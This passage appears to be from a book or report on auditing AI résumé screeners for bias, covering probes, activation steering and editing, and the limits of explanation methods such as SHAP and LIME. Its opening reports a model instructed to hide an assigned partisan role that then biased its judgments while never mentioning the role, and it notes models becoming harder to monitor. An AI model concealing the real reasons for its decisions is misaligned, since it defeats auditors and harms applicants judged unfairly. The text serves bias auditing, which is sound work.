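An employer or vendor can also instruct a model to hide the reasons for its decisions. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged political statements while posing as a radical Republican, it agreed with them 32 points more often than usual and mentioned the role in 48% of the relevant responses. When it was also told to conceal the role, it agreed 39 points more often than usual and never mentioned the role. An auditor should therefore ask to see a résumé screener's instructions before relying on its stated reasons.

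*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so auditors may have less text to compare with the models' decisions.

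## Looking for identity inside a language model

An applicant's sex can change a language model's decision without appearing in the model's stated reasons. An auditor with access to the model's activations can look for it there. Anyone can download an open model and read or change its activations, but an employer that uses a commercial model usually sees only the text it produces. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models, many of them small.

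### Reading and changing activations

For each word or word fragment in a résumé, every layer of the model produces a list of activations, h. A linear probe for sex estimates

P(woman) = σ(w · h + b).

Here w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts that sum plus a constant b into a probability. The auditor sets w and b by training the probe on texts about people whose sex is known. The weights also define a direction, and moving h along it raises the probability the probe assigns to the applicant being a woman.

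A quicker way to find a direction is to average the activations for texts about women, do the same for men, and subtract. In steering, the auditor adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations while the model is running,

h′ = h + αd,

and checks whether the output changes.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. One, g, is 6 for men and 4 for women, and the other, q, measures qualifications. A probe that checked whether g was above 5 would identify every applicant's sex. If the later layers computed the score as 10q, the model would contain this information without using it, and steering g wouldn't change the score. If they computed it as 10q + 2g, men would score 4 points more than equally qualified women. The probe would be perfectly accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't show whether sex affects the decision.

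Steering can also mislead. If the auditor added 50 to g in the second model, the score would rise by 100 points, although being a man adds only 4. To tell how much a direction affects real decisions, she also needs to know how much real applicants differ along it.

Researchers can also estimate how much an identity contributes to the decision at each layer. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* does this for the open model Olmo-3-32B, before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions. In the early layers, the training made almost no difference. By the final layer, it had raised the contribution of being Black by 0.440 and of being a woman by 0.267, and lowered the contribution of being disabled by 0.083. These shifts are in the same direction as the changes in hiring decisions across the models studied, so they are more informative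 than a probe's accuracy.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can also miss information that is present. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show that the result depends heavily on m, the share of test texts that contain an explicit identity marker such as "woman" or "Muslim". The best AUC a probe can reach is

AUC = m² Φ(s/√2) + 2m(1 − m) Φ(s/(2√2)) + ½(1 − m)²,

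where s is the distance between the two groups' marked texts in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula assumes that each group's activations form a bell-shaped cluster, and that unmarked texts lie midway between the clusters and carry no information about the group.

AUC measures how well the probe ranks pairs of texts, one from each group. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text has a marker. When neither has a marker, the probe can only guess. When the groups are far apart, both Φ values are close to 1, so if 30% of the texts have markers, the AUC is at most 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755.

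Hai and Li tested this on six models and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations. When 30% had one, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the theoretical maximum because the probes had only 300 sentences. The models were the same in both tests, so neither figure alone measures how biased they are.

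A useful probe mainly requires m to exceed a threshold, which falls as the number of test texts, n, rises. When the groups are far apart, the threshold for detecting a signal half the time is roughly 1.645/√(3n), or 5.5% for 300 texts. If markers appeared in 5% of résumés, an auditor would need about 870 résumés for an 80% chance of detecting them, even with the best possible probe. She would need about 1,700 if she repeatedly split the same résumés into training and test sets, as Hai and Li did. If she used fewer and found no signal, she should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

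A linear probe can also fail because of the shape of the data. If the activations lie on a curved surface, two groups can be far apart along the surface but close together in straight-line distance, which is what a linear probe uses. More flexible probes should help in theory, but on real models they usually did worse than linear ones because they needed more data.

Unmarked texts can still carry information about identity. Hai and Li applied a gender probe trained on marked sentences to sentences that named only an occupation. The probe separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. Removing names and pronouns from a résumé would therefore leave some of the information that a gender probe detects.

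### Race cues in clinical notes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) used probes to find individual neurons associated with race in three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their data included about 9,900 machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups and 17,281 sentences from clinical notes. On the toxic statements, the probes identified the racial group about 75% of the time.

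Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector, v, to the model's activations. Hu and colleagues compared v with the probe's direction for each group, w, using

score = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. From the final four layers they took the 20 highest-scoring neurons, then kept those whose associated words clearly matched the group. This last step would discard a neuron that represents race through words the researchers did not recognise as racial.

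Race cues were spread over many neurons and mixed with geography, language and culture. One neuron in Llama was associated with Chinese surnames and another with China and Beijing. All three models had neurons for Native Americans that were associated with colonial vocabulary. Some neurons were not very selective. Neurons for Asian and Native American people often responded weakly or negatively to text about those groups, while neurons for Latino people responded clearly to text about Latino people, with average activations of 0.83 in Llama and 0.71 in Qwen.

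The clinical notes sometimes state a patient's race directly and sometimes only hint at it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter. Probes trained on direct mentions picked out words such as "African" and "Asian". Probes trained on indirect mentions picked out Haiti and the Caribbean for Black patients, and Russia for white patients, because Russian was the most common language among the white patients in these notes. An auditor who applied the indirect-mention probe for white patients to American résumés might detect Russian connections and miss most white applicants.

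To test whether the neurons affected the output, Hu and colleagues asked the models to infer patients' race from the indirect mentions. They then set the activations of the neurons linked to the most common wrong answer to strongly negative values, to push the models away from that answer. The table shows results for the weakest of three intervention strengths, applied to the neurons found from direct mentions.

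| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before the intervention | 36 | 21 | 413 |
| Most common error | White patient labelled Asian (27) | White patient labelled Black (16) | White patient labelled Asian (395) |
| Correct answers after the intervention | 100% | 75% | About 80% |

The intervention removed the original wrong answer from all three models, but Mistral and Llama often gave a different wrong answer instead. Changing the neurons found from indirect mentions worked less well and left some of the original errors. At the highest strength, Qwen failed to give a usable answer 63% of the time.

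These success rates are less impressive than they look because they come from patients whom the models had misclassified. Suppressing "Asian" when the right answer is "white" is bound to help, but the same change could worsen answers for Asian patients. Activation levels also explain little about individual errors. The average activation of Qwen's direct "Asian" neurons was 5.85 for white patients it labelled Asian and 6.04 for white patients it labelled correctly.

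The task was also to name a race, so it is unsurprising that neurons associated with racial words affected the answer. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons influence a diagnosis or treatment. They argue that bias arises from how a model uses its representation of race in a particular task, and that the representation is not a problem in itself.

### A direction for expertise

In hiring, an auditor may care less about whether a model represents an applicant's sex than about whether it represents women as less competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged the activations for sentences in which people described themselves as experts, subtracted the average for novices, and called the result e. A person's expertise score is

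E = h · e / ‖e‖,

which measures how far the activations extend in the expert direction.

They then steered the models while the models evaluated 111 résumés for an IT job, each under four names that varied the applicant's race and gender. They also derived a second direction from résumés that suited the advertised job and résumés that didn't.

| Hiring rate | Steered towards expertise | Not steered | Steered away from expertise |
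|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, general direction | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, general direction | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, general direction | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, hiring direction | 50.7% | 48.9% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, hiring direction | 81.1% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, hiring direction | 100.0% | 95.3% | 2.7% |

Both directions could change decisions, but this does not mean the models normally relied on them. Steering Llama away from general expertise cut its hiring rate by more than half. Yet without steering, the applicants it rejected often scored higher on that direction than those it hired.

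Fuentes and Mueller conclude that identity affects a model's internal estimate of competence even when its outputs show no disparity. Their evidence for race and gender is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In a separate test, users mentioned their identity while asking work-related questions. According to the main text, Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, but the caption to the chart of expertise scores and reading levels reports no significant differences by gender or race. The caption may refer only to the reading levels of the models' answers, though this is unclear.

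The results are clearer for hiring, where the main text again describes internal differences between groups but the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. One of the larger gaps was in Gemma-2-9B, where scores on the hiring direction averaged about 16.0 for Black applicants and 15.4 for white applicants.

Socioeconomic status had a more consistent effect, but it also changed the outputs, with the models tending to write simpler answers for users who described themselves as low-income. The best-supported difference could therefore be detected from the outputs alone, and the supposedly hidden differences may be due to chance.

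The hiring test was also too small to establish that the decisions were fair. For the two Gemma models, the margin of error on each group's hiring rate was between 7 and 10 percentage points. The test could easily have missed a gap of 3 points, which is as large as some that Gao and colleagues found by swapping names.

### Editing race and gender out of a hiring decision

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a gap in language models' hiring decisions, then looked for its cause inside the models. They swapped names on real IT résumés and instructed the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the prompt included a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points.

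Across all tests, gaps reached 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described the technology company Meta. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this last test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

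In four open models, Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. They found a direction u for race and another for gender by comparing average activations on a separate, artificial dataset. For each direction, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. It moves every applicant to the same point along u and leaves the rest of h alone. In the invented model that computes 10q + 2g, it would set g to 5 for everyone, which would close the 4-point gap without changing the average score. Setting g to zero would also close the gap, but would lower the average score by 10 points. In early trials, this cruder method left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

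After the edit, gaps in decisions were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop in Gemma-3 12B. The edit eliminated most of the gap by removing an existing difference in the activations, rather than by pushing them towards an extreme value. This is better evidence that the models use that difference than most steering experiments provide.

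The edit also worked on cues other than names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks had not used colleges to build the race direction, but removing it greatly reduced this preference, which suggests that the models treated the college partly as a sign of race.

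The study covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and it did not test combinations of race and gender. If a model represented Black women along a third direction, separate from those for race and gender, the edit could fail to remove a bias against them.

### Whether one direction can stand for race

The college result supports the view that a single direction can represent race in different settings. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found more mixed results with Gemma 2B. They searched for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions out of the model's 2,048. To test it, they combined the activations for two applicants, s and t:

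h′ = P⊥h(t) + P h(s),

where P keeps the part of the activations inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. If the subspace represents race, the edited model should make the same decision as when it reads t's qualifications under s's name. This is similar to the test that Mossé and colleagues use for treating race as an abstraction. The decisions matched up to 85% of the time for university admissions and 84% for hiring.

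Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races reduced measured bias by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In a separate test, the subspace found on admissions also reduced bias in hiring by 63%, although removing a random subspace reduced it by 46%. When the same facts appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit no longer worked properly, and the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit did hardly better than averaging all the activations at that layer.

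Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks edited larger models, at every word and every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the end of the prompt and chose the subspace by whether it reproduced the model's yes-or-no answers, so their subspace may represent part of the decision as well as race.

Indirect cues seem to make a shared direction harder to find. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked five models for film recommendations after conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age through details such as food or slang. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, they tried to rebuild the resulting change in activations from the changes each cue caused alone:

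v(both) ≈ αv(first) + βv(second).

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the fit averaged 0.65. It fell to about 0.10 when the single-cue changes came from a different conversation about the same identities. Much of what the models represented was therefore specific to the conversation, and some of it may have been the topic rather than the user's identity.

The recommendations themselves changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate effects. Some of this shortfall could come from the measure, which counts any difference between two sets of films as a positive distance. The sum would then count unrelated changes twice.

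Yan and colleagues also removed one identity's average direction while leaving the other's in place. In Mistral-7B, removing gender cut the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and barely affected race-stereotyped ones. In Qwen3-8B, race and age were harder to separate, and removing one made both kinds of stereotyped film less common.

A direction can thus be good enough to correct a particular decision without capturing everything a model represents about race. An auditor should check it again whenever the task, the format or the kind of cue changes. She also has to decide whether the edit should cover attributes such as having attended a historically Black university, which some people count as part of race and others as a qualification.

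### Whether an unused difference is discrimination

Suppose a model represents women as less expert than men, but this never changes a score or a decision. This is arguably not discrimination, because nobody has been treated worse. Direct discrimination in EU law requires less favourable treatment, and the American but-for test requires a different outcome. A model that processes names and pronouns correctly will usually contain information about sex, so if containing it were enough to count as discrimination, almost every language model would discriminate.

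The other answer is that a lower estimate of women's competence is already a bias, whether or not it affects the decision. Fuentes and Mueller define bias as irrelevant attributes influencing a model's internal reasoning about what a person can do. People would criticise a recruiter who privately considered women less able, even if she always hired fairly. This argument does not apply to a model that merely registers an applicant's sex. It also holds only if the direction represents competence and a model's activations are enough like a recruiter's beliefs to deserve the same criticism.

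The first answer fits the law better, but an auditor can't establish "never" from one prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, models that looked almost unbiased under simple prompts showed large gaps once the prompt described a real company. An internal difference is therefore a reason to test more job advertisements, formats and selection rates. If any of these produces a gap in decisions that closes when the auditor removes the internal difference, the model is using that difference.

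## Measuring whether the explanations are accurate

Suppose an auditor runs SHAP on a résumé screener and the chart shows a small bar for sex. To interpret this, she needs to know how often the method produces such a chart for biased models and how often for unbiased ones. She can't measure this on the screener, because nobody knows yet whether it is biased, so she needs test models whose biases she already knows.

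Researchers use four kinds of test to judge explanation methods. Only the last two in the table answer her question directly.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Compares the explanation with the model's outputs | The features ranked highest have the most effect |
| Stability | Changes the input slightly, or runs the method again | The explanation stays much the same |
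| Planted bias | Explains a model with a bias of known form and size | The explanation reveals the bias |
| Unbiased control | Explains a similar model without that bias | The explanation raises no alarm |

### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how well an explanation agrees with the model. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's output falls when the features that the explanation ranks highest are removed. Sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when only those features are kept. A third measure applies to methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs similar to one applicant's, and is how closely the two models' outputs agree.

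An explanation can have high fidelity and still miss discrimination. A hypothetical screener gives 30 points for a certificate and 20 for long experience, and deducts 4 from women. Each of these three features applies to half the applicants, independently of the others. A feature worth d points that half the applicants have adds d²/4 to the variance of the scores, so the three features add 225, 100 and 4. An explanation that left out sex would still account for 325/329 = 98.8% of the variance. Yet the 4-point deduction could keep any woman near the pass mark off the shortlist.

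Deleting features also creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training, such as a résumé with no work history, and the model may respond to them erratically. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds softer measures, which partly mask each word in proportion to its importance.

An explanation is unstable if, for example, its main reason for a rejection changes when the applicant's experience goes from 60 months to 61. Unstable explanations are weak evidence, but a stable one can be useless, as when software prints the same chart for everybody. Some instability is also correct, since the explanation should change at 60 months if the screener has a cut-off there.

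Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods in controlled settings where they knew the correct explanations. They found that a reliable evaluation needs repeated runs with different random seeds. They also found that correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. This is a problem for bias audits, because a proxy is usually correlated with the protected attribute.

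### Planting a bias and building a control

To find out how well a method detects sex bias, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Take realistic applications and apply one rule to decide who should be shortlisted. Train the control models on those decisions.
2. Change a known share of the decisions, for example by rejecting a fifth of the qualified women. Train the biased models on the result and keep everything else the same.
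3. Run matched pairs through every model. A model may fail to learn the planted bias, and a control may have a bias that nobody planted.
4. Decide what counts as an alarm, such as sex appearing among the five most important features, before looking at any explanation.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which models are biased read the explanations, then count the alarms in each set.

The controls should keep the real differences between women's and men's careers. Those differences could make an unbiased model look biased, so removing them would make the test too easy. *Do explanations expose bias?*, a study of human readers by Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, used a fair face-recognition model trained on balanced data and two biased models. One biased model was trained on data in which light-skinned faces appeared only from the front, and the other on data in which dark-skinned faces appeared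 only from the front.

The planted biases should also vary in size and form. In the 120-applicant experiment by Huang and colleagues, averaged SHAP values missed a bias that affected only Black women. A test limited to separate race and sex biases would not have exposed this weakness. A method may also detect a bias that works through a column labelled "sex" but miss the same bias when it works through career breaks.

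An auditor also needs a fair number of models, because if she explains 20 controls and gets no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. She will probably have to build the models herself, since *ExplainBench* (2025) reports that socially sensitive fields have no standard benchmark for comparing explanation methods.

### Why the false-alarm rate matters

Suppose 10 out of 100 screeners are biased, and a method flags 90% of the biased ones and 20% of the unbiased ones.

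| Invented figures | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Biased screeners | 9 | 1 |
| Unbiased screeners | 18 | 72 |

Of the 27 alarms, 18 are false. A developer could truthfully advertise that the method catches 90% of biased models, and yet an alarm would be wrong two times out of three. If p is the share of models that are biased, s the share of biased models flagged and f the share of unbiased models flagged, the probability that a flagged model is biased is

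sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1, this is 0.09 / 0.27, or one third. If half of the screeners were biased, the same method would give 45 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 82% of alarms would be right. An auditor who examines a screener because many women have complained about it can therefore give an alarm more weight than a regulator who scans every product on the market.

A follow-up test can remove many of the false alarms if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the original method. A second attribution method might share the first one's weaknesses. A matched-pair test is a better choice because it measures the model's response directly.

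### Doctors and nurses

In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) ran an early test with five versions of an image classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses. In one version's training pictures, every doctor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Another version had the reverse, two had milder imbalances, and the control had equal numbers of men and women in each job.

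They explained the models with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. For each model, they examined 200 explanations and counted an explanation as a sign of gender bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear.

| Men among the doctors in training | Gap in accuracy between groups (points) | Explanations suggesting gender bias |
|---|---|---|
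| All | 19.4 | 19% |
| Three quarters | 3.7 | 20% |
| Half (the control) | 2.0 | 16% |
| One quarter | 9.2 | 18% |
| None | 25.9 | 19% |

The accuracy gap was about ten times as large in the fully biased models as in the control, but the share of suspicious explanations hardly changed. With 200 explanations per model, a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Someone who saw only a biased model's explanations would have found plenty of evidence of bias, but the control's explanations contained nearly as much.

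Tong and Kagal did better when they compared how often suspicious explanations accompanied wrong answers in different groups. This measure was lowest for the control, at 10.8, and reached 59.6 when all the doctors were men. But calculating it requires the correct answers and each person's gender, which the explanations were supposed to make unnecessary. For a single attribute, they found that labelling the pictures and comparing accuracy worked better than any of their explanation-based measures.

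### Three methods on census data

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict who earns more than $50,000. They used US census data from 1994 and data from 2023 for California and Louisiana. They explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactual explanations.

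In the table, the gap is the difference in how often the model predicted a high income for men and women, or for white and Black people. The LIME and SHAP columns show how much more the attribute contributed to the predictions for men or white people. The DiCE column shows how much more often counterfactuals changed the attribute for women or Black people.

| Data and attribute | Gap (points) | Gap after retraining without the attribute | LIME | SHAP | DiCE (points) |
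|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, sex | 16.5 | 15.2 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 |
| California, sex | 10.8 | 6.4 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 |
| Louisiana, sex | 25.6 | 12.9 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 |
| 1994, race | 9.9 | 10.2 | 0.002 | −0.092 | 66 |
| California, race | 13.7 | 12.4 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 52 |
| Louisiana, race | 26.1 | 15.5 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 62 |

All three methods suggest bias in the Louisiana models, where the gaps were largest. Their results for race differ in the 1994 data. LIME attributed almost no influence to race, SHAP suggested that race slightly favoured Black people, and DiCE changed race far more often for Black people than for white people.

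Papanikou and colleagues tested the methods' fidelity on 500 people from the 1994 data. They replaced each person's features with average values, in the order of importance each method gave, and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. It fell faster with all three rankings than with a random one, so they concluded that the methods were consistent and that auditors could trust them to some extent. But the methods disagreed about race on the same data.

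The retraining results offer a rough check on the explanations. Removing sex reduced the gap most in Louisiana, less in California and hardly at all in the 1994 data. The SHAP values for sex are in the same order, but the LIME values are not. Removing race from the 1994 data left the gap almost unchanged, which makes DiCE's 66 points look like a false alarm. Retraining isn't a reliable standard, though, because proxies can gain influence when an attribute is removed, as marital status and relationship did when sex was removed from the 1994 data.

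Every model in the study had unequal outcomes, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate. A control might have explained the DiCE results, because a tool that draws its alternatives from mostly white high earners will usually change a Black person's race even when the model ignores race.

### Identity words in hate speech

A large attribution to an identity word isn't enough to show that a hate-speech detector is biased, because the word's role depends on the sentence. "Women have no business voting" is abusive because it is about women. Few people would object if it were about ten-year-olds. The detector should therefore rely on "women" when it classifies that sentence, but the word should make no difference in "Women queued to vote".

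*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* describes an attempt to address this by measuring bias separately from the explanations. The researchers took online comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion, swapped that group for another, and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They excluded comments with slurs because slurs can be legitimate evidence of abuse. They then calculated the correlation between the attribution to the identity word and the effect of the swap for each of 16 variants of explanation methods.

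The swap is an imperfect standard because it can change what a comment means. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes false when "Muslims" is replaced with "Christians", and a comment may be more threatening to one group than to another. Some of what the study counts as bias could therefore be a correct response to the changed meaning.

The table shows some of the results for comments about race. BERT is an older model that the researchers trained for this task, while Qwen3-4B is a newer one that follows written instructions. Occlusion removes words. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's representation, and integrated gradients adds up that sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the real one. Attention uses the weights the model gives to different words.

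| Method | BERT: fidelity | BERT: correlation with bias | Qwen3-4B: fidelity | Qwen3-4B: correlation with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, ignoring plus and minus signs | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, overall magnitude | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |

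The fidelity figures measure comprehensiveness, so higher is better. In BERT, the method with the lowest fidelity in the table detected bias best. In Qwen3-4B, integrated gradients had higher fidelity than the gradient method but was almost useless for detecting bias. One likely reason is that fidelity depends on every word in the comment, while the bias test concerns only the identity words. Another is that the fidelity test deletes words, while the bias test swaps them.

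Explanations could pick out biased decisions in Qwen3-4B despite a correlation of only 0.32. The researchers ranked 4,000 predictions by the gradient attribution to the identity word and split them in half. Swapping the group changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. When they instead asked the model whether bias had influenced its answers, it said yes in only 86 cases, and those were less biased on average than the rest.

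An auditor may not need a complete list of identity words. The researchers repeated the gender tests using attributions to only five pronouns, while still measuring bias with the full list of 222 words per gender. The results barely changed.

Explanations were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers compared seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each newer model, some of which used methods meant to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average attribution to identity words and checked the ranking against bias on new comments. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the groups in a few hundred comments and measuring the change. The researchers suggest that attempts to reduce bias alter the attributions themselves, which makes them hard to compare between models. An employer choosing between two screeners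 should therefore run the same matched pairs through both rather than compare the size of their SHAP bars.

The researchers also used explanations to guide training, by penalising a model for large attributions to identity words. Doing this to BERT with integrated gradients reduced the racial gap in missed toxic comments from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about one point. But it increased the racial gap in non-toxic comments wrongly flagged as toxic from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen with that gap in mind.

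### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some questions about a model cannot be answered with common attribution methods. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model's output is just the sum of separate scores for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's score.

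In an invented example, a third of the applicants are 30 years old, a third are 50 and a third are 70. Each of three screeners adds points for age to points for everything else. The SHAP value of age for a 50-year-old is the points she gets for her age minus the average points for age across all applicants.

| Points for being aged | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 70 | SHAP value at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
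| Being older lowers the score around 50 | 20 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 10 | −10 |
| Age makes no difference around 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | −10 |
| Being older raises the score around 50 | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | −10 |

In each case, the average is 10 points and her SHAP value is −10. That value is accurate, because she gets 10 fewer points for her age than average. But we can't tell from it whether she would have scored higher at 45, which is closer to what a claimant in an age discrimination case needs to know. That depends on how the screener scores people around 50, while her SHAP value also depends on how it scores people aged 30 and 70.

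Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any attribution and any pair of behaviours near the applicant. Suppose an auditor uses attributions to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. Her sensitivity is the lowest probability with which she detects it in any model that has it. Her specificity is the lowest probability with which she clears any model that doesn't. The theorem states that

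specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would do equally well, scoring 0.5 on each. If the auditor is at least 90% likely to detect an age penalty in every model that has one, there must be models without the penalty that she is about 90% likely to wrongly flag.

The theorem requires the model to belong to a class flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. The average must include people outside the applicant's neighbourhood. The feature must also take a range of values, as age, years of experience and the length of a career break do. A column with only "male" and "female" does not meet this condition, though its attributions can still mislead when features interact. Finally, the auditor must rely on the attributions for one applicant and have no other knowledge that rules out models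 that behave differently near the applicant than elsewhere. She could learn more from explanations for many applicants. In the example, a screener's SHAP values for 30- and 70-year-olds would distinguish it from the other two.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how methods perform on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

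They propose testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. As an example, they consider whether changing any of ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. To test age alone, the auditor would need far fewer runs, and the method would amount to a matched-pair test with several ages instead of two.

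The owner of a biased model can also make its explanations look unbiased. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Planted-bias tests don't remove this limit, because they measure how well a method detects particular biases in models that nobody designed to produce misleading explanations.

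### Less accurate explanations for some groups

A method's average fidelity can be high even when its explanations for a minority are poor. If fidelity is 95% for 900 applicants and 70% for the other 100, the average is 92.5%. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposed a framework for measuring differences in explanation quality between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reported significant gaps in fidelity between groups across four methods, four datasets and two kinds of model. Training the explanation methods more robustly narrowed the gaps in some cases. A simulation suggested that fairer explanations could substantially improve the accuracy of decisions about the groups with the worst explanations.

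Dhaini and colleagues looked for gender gaps in explanations of text classification. They applied six attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, to five language models. One of their datasets contains 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. The models had to identify the gender, so correct predictions had to depend on the gendered words. Other tasks included recognising stereotypes and predicting reoffending from short descriptions of defendants.

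The researchers scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, stability and complexity. All six explanation methods could produce statistically significant gender gaps, and gaps appeared on all seven measures. An explanation could therefore be less faithful or harder to read depending on whether the sentence was about a woman or a man. Significant gaps are not necessarily large. An auditor who repeated the study would also be testing 210 combinations of method, model and measure for each dataset, and chance alone would make about ten look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

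The gaps persisted when the language models learned only from balanced data. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods are mainly responsible. This is plausible, but balanced data do not guarantee that the models process "he" and "she" in the same way, so part of the gap may still come from the models.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, studied how data and models contribute to such gaps. They generated artificial data, so that they could change one property at a time, and explained the resulting models with LIME. Three problems increased the gap in the quality of explanations between groups:

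- The training data did not represent one group properly. A screener might learn from few women with long careers and then have to score many.
- A feature's relationship to the outcome differed between groups. A career break might predict little about women's performance but more about men's.
- The model lacked a feature that affected the outcome, such as whether an applicant had been caring for a relative.

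The effects were stronger in neural networks than in simpler linear models. Mhasawade and colleagues found similar effects for the last two problems in real census data.

The career-break example shows context-dependent identity. If such differences also make explanations less accurate for one group, a method may work worst for the people whose treatment the auditor most needs to check. She should plant the same bias against each group in turn and compare the detection rates. If the method finds 90% of the biases against white women but only 50% of those against Black women, finding no bias in the screener is much weaker evidence of fair treatment for Black women than for white women.

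## Interpreting explanations with social knowledge and affected people

People can misread even an accurate explanation. If SHAP shows that a résumé screener marked an applicant down for her college, only a reader who knows it is a women's college will suspect sex discrimination. Huang and colleagues argue for involving the people a bias harms because readers differ in this kind of knowledge.

### The argument from interpretive resources

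In paraphrase, their argument runs as follows:

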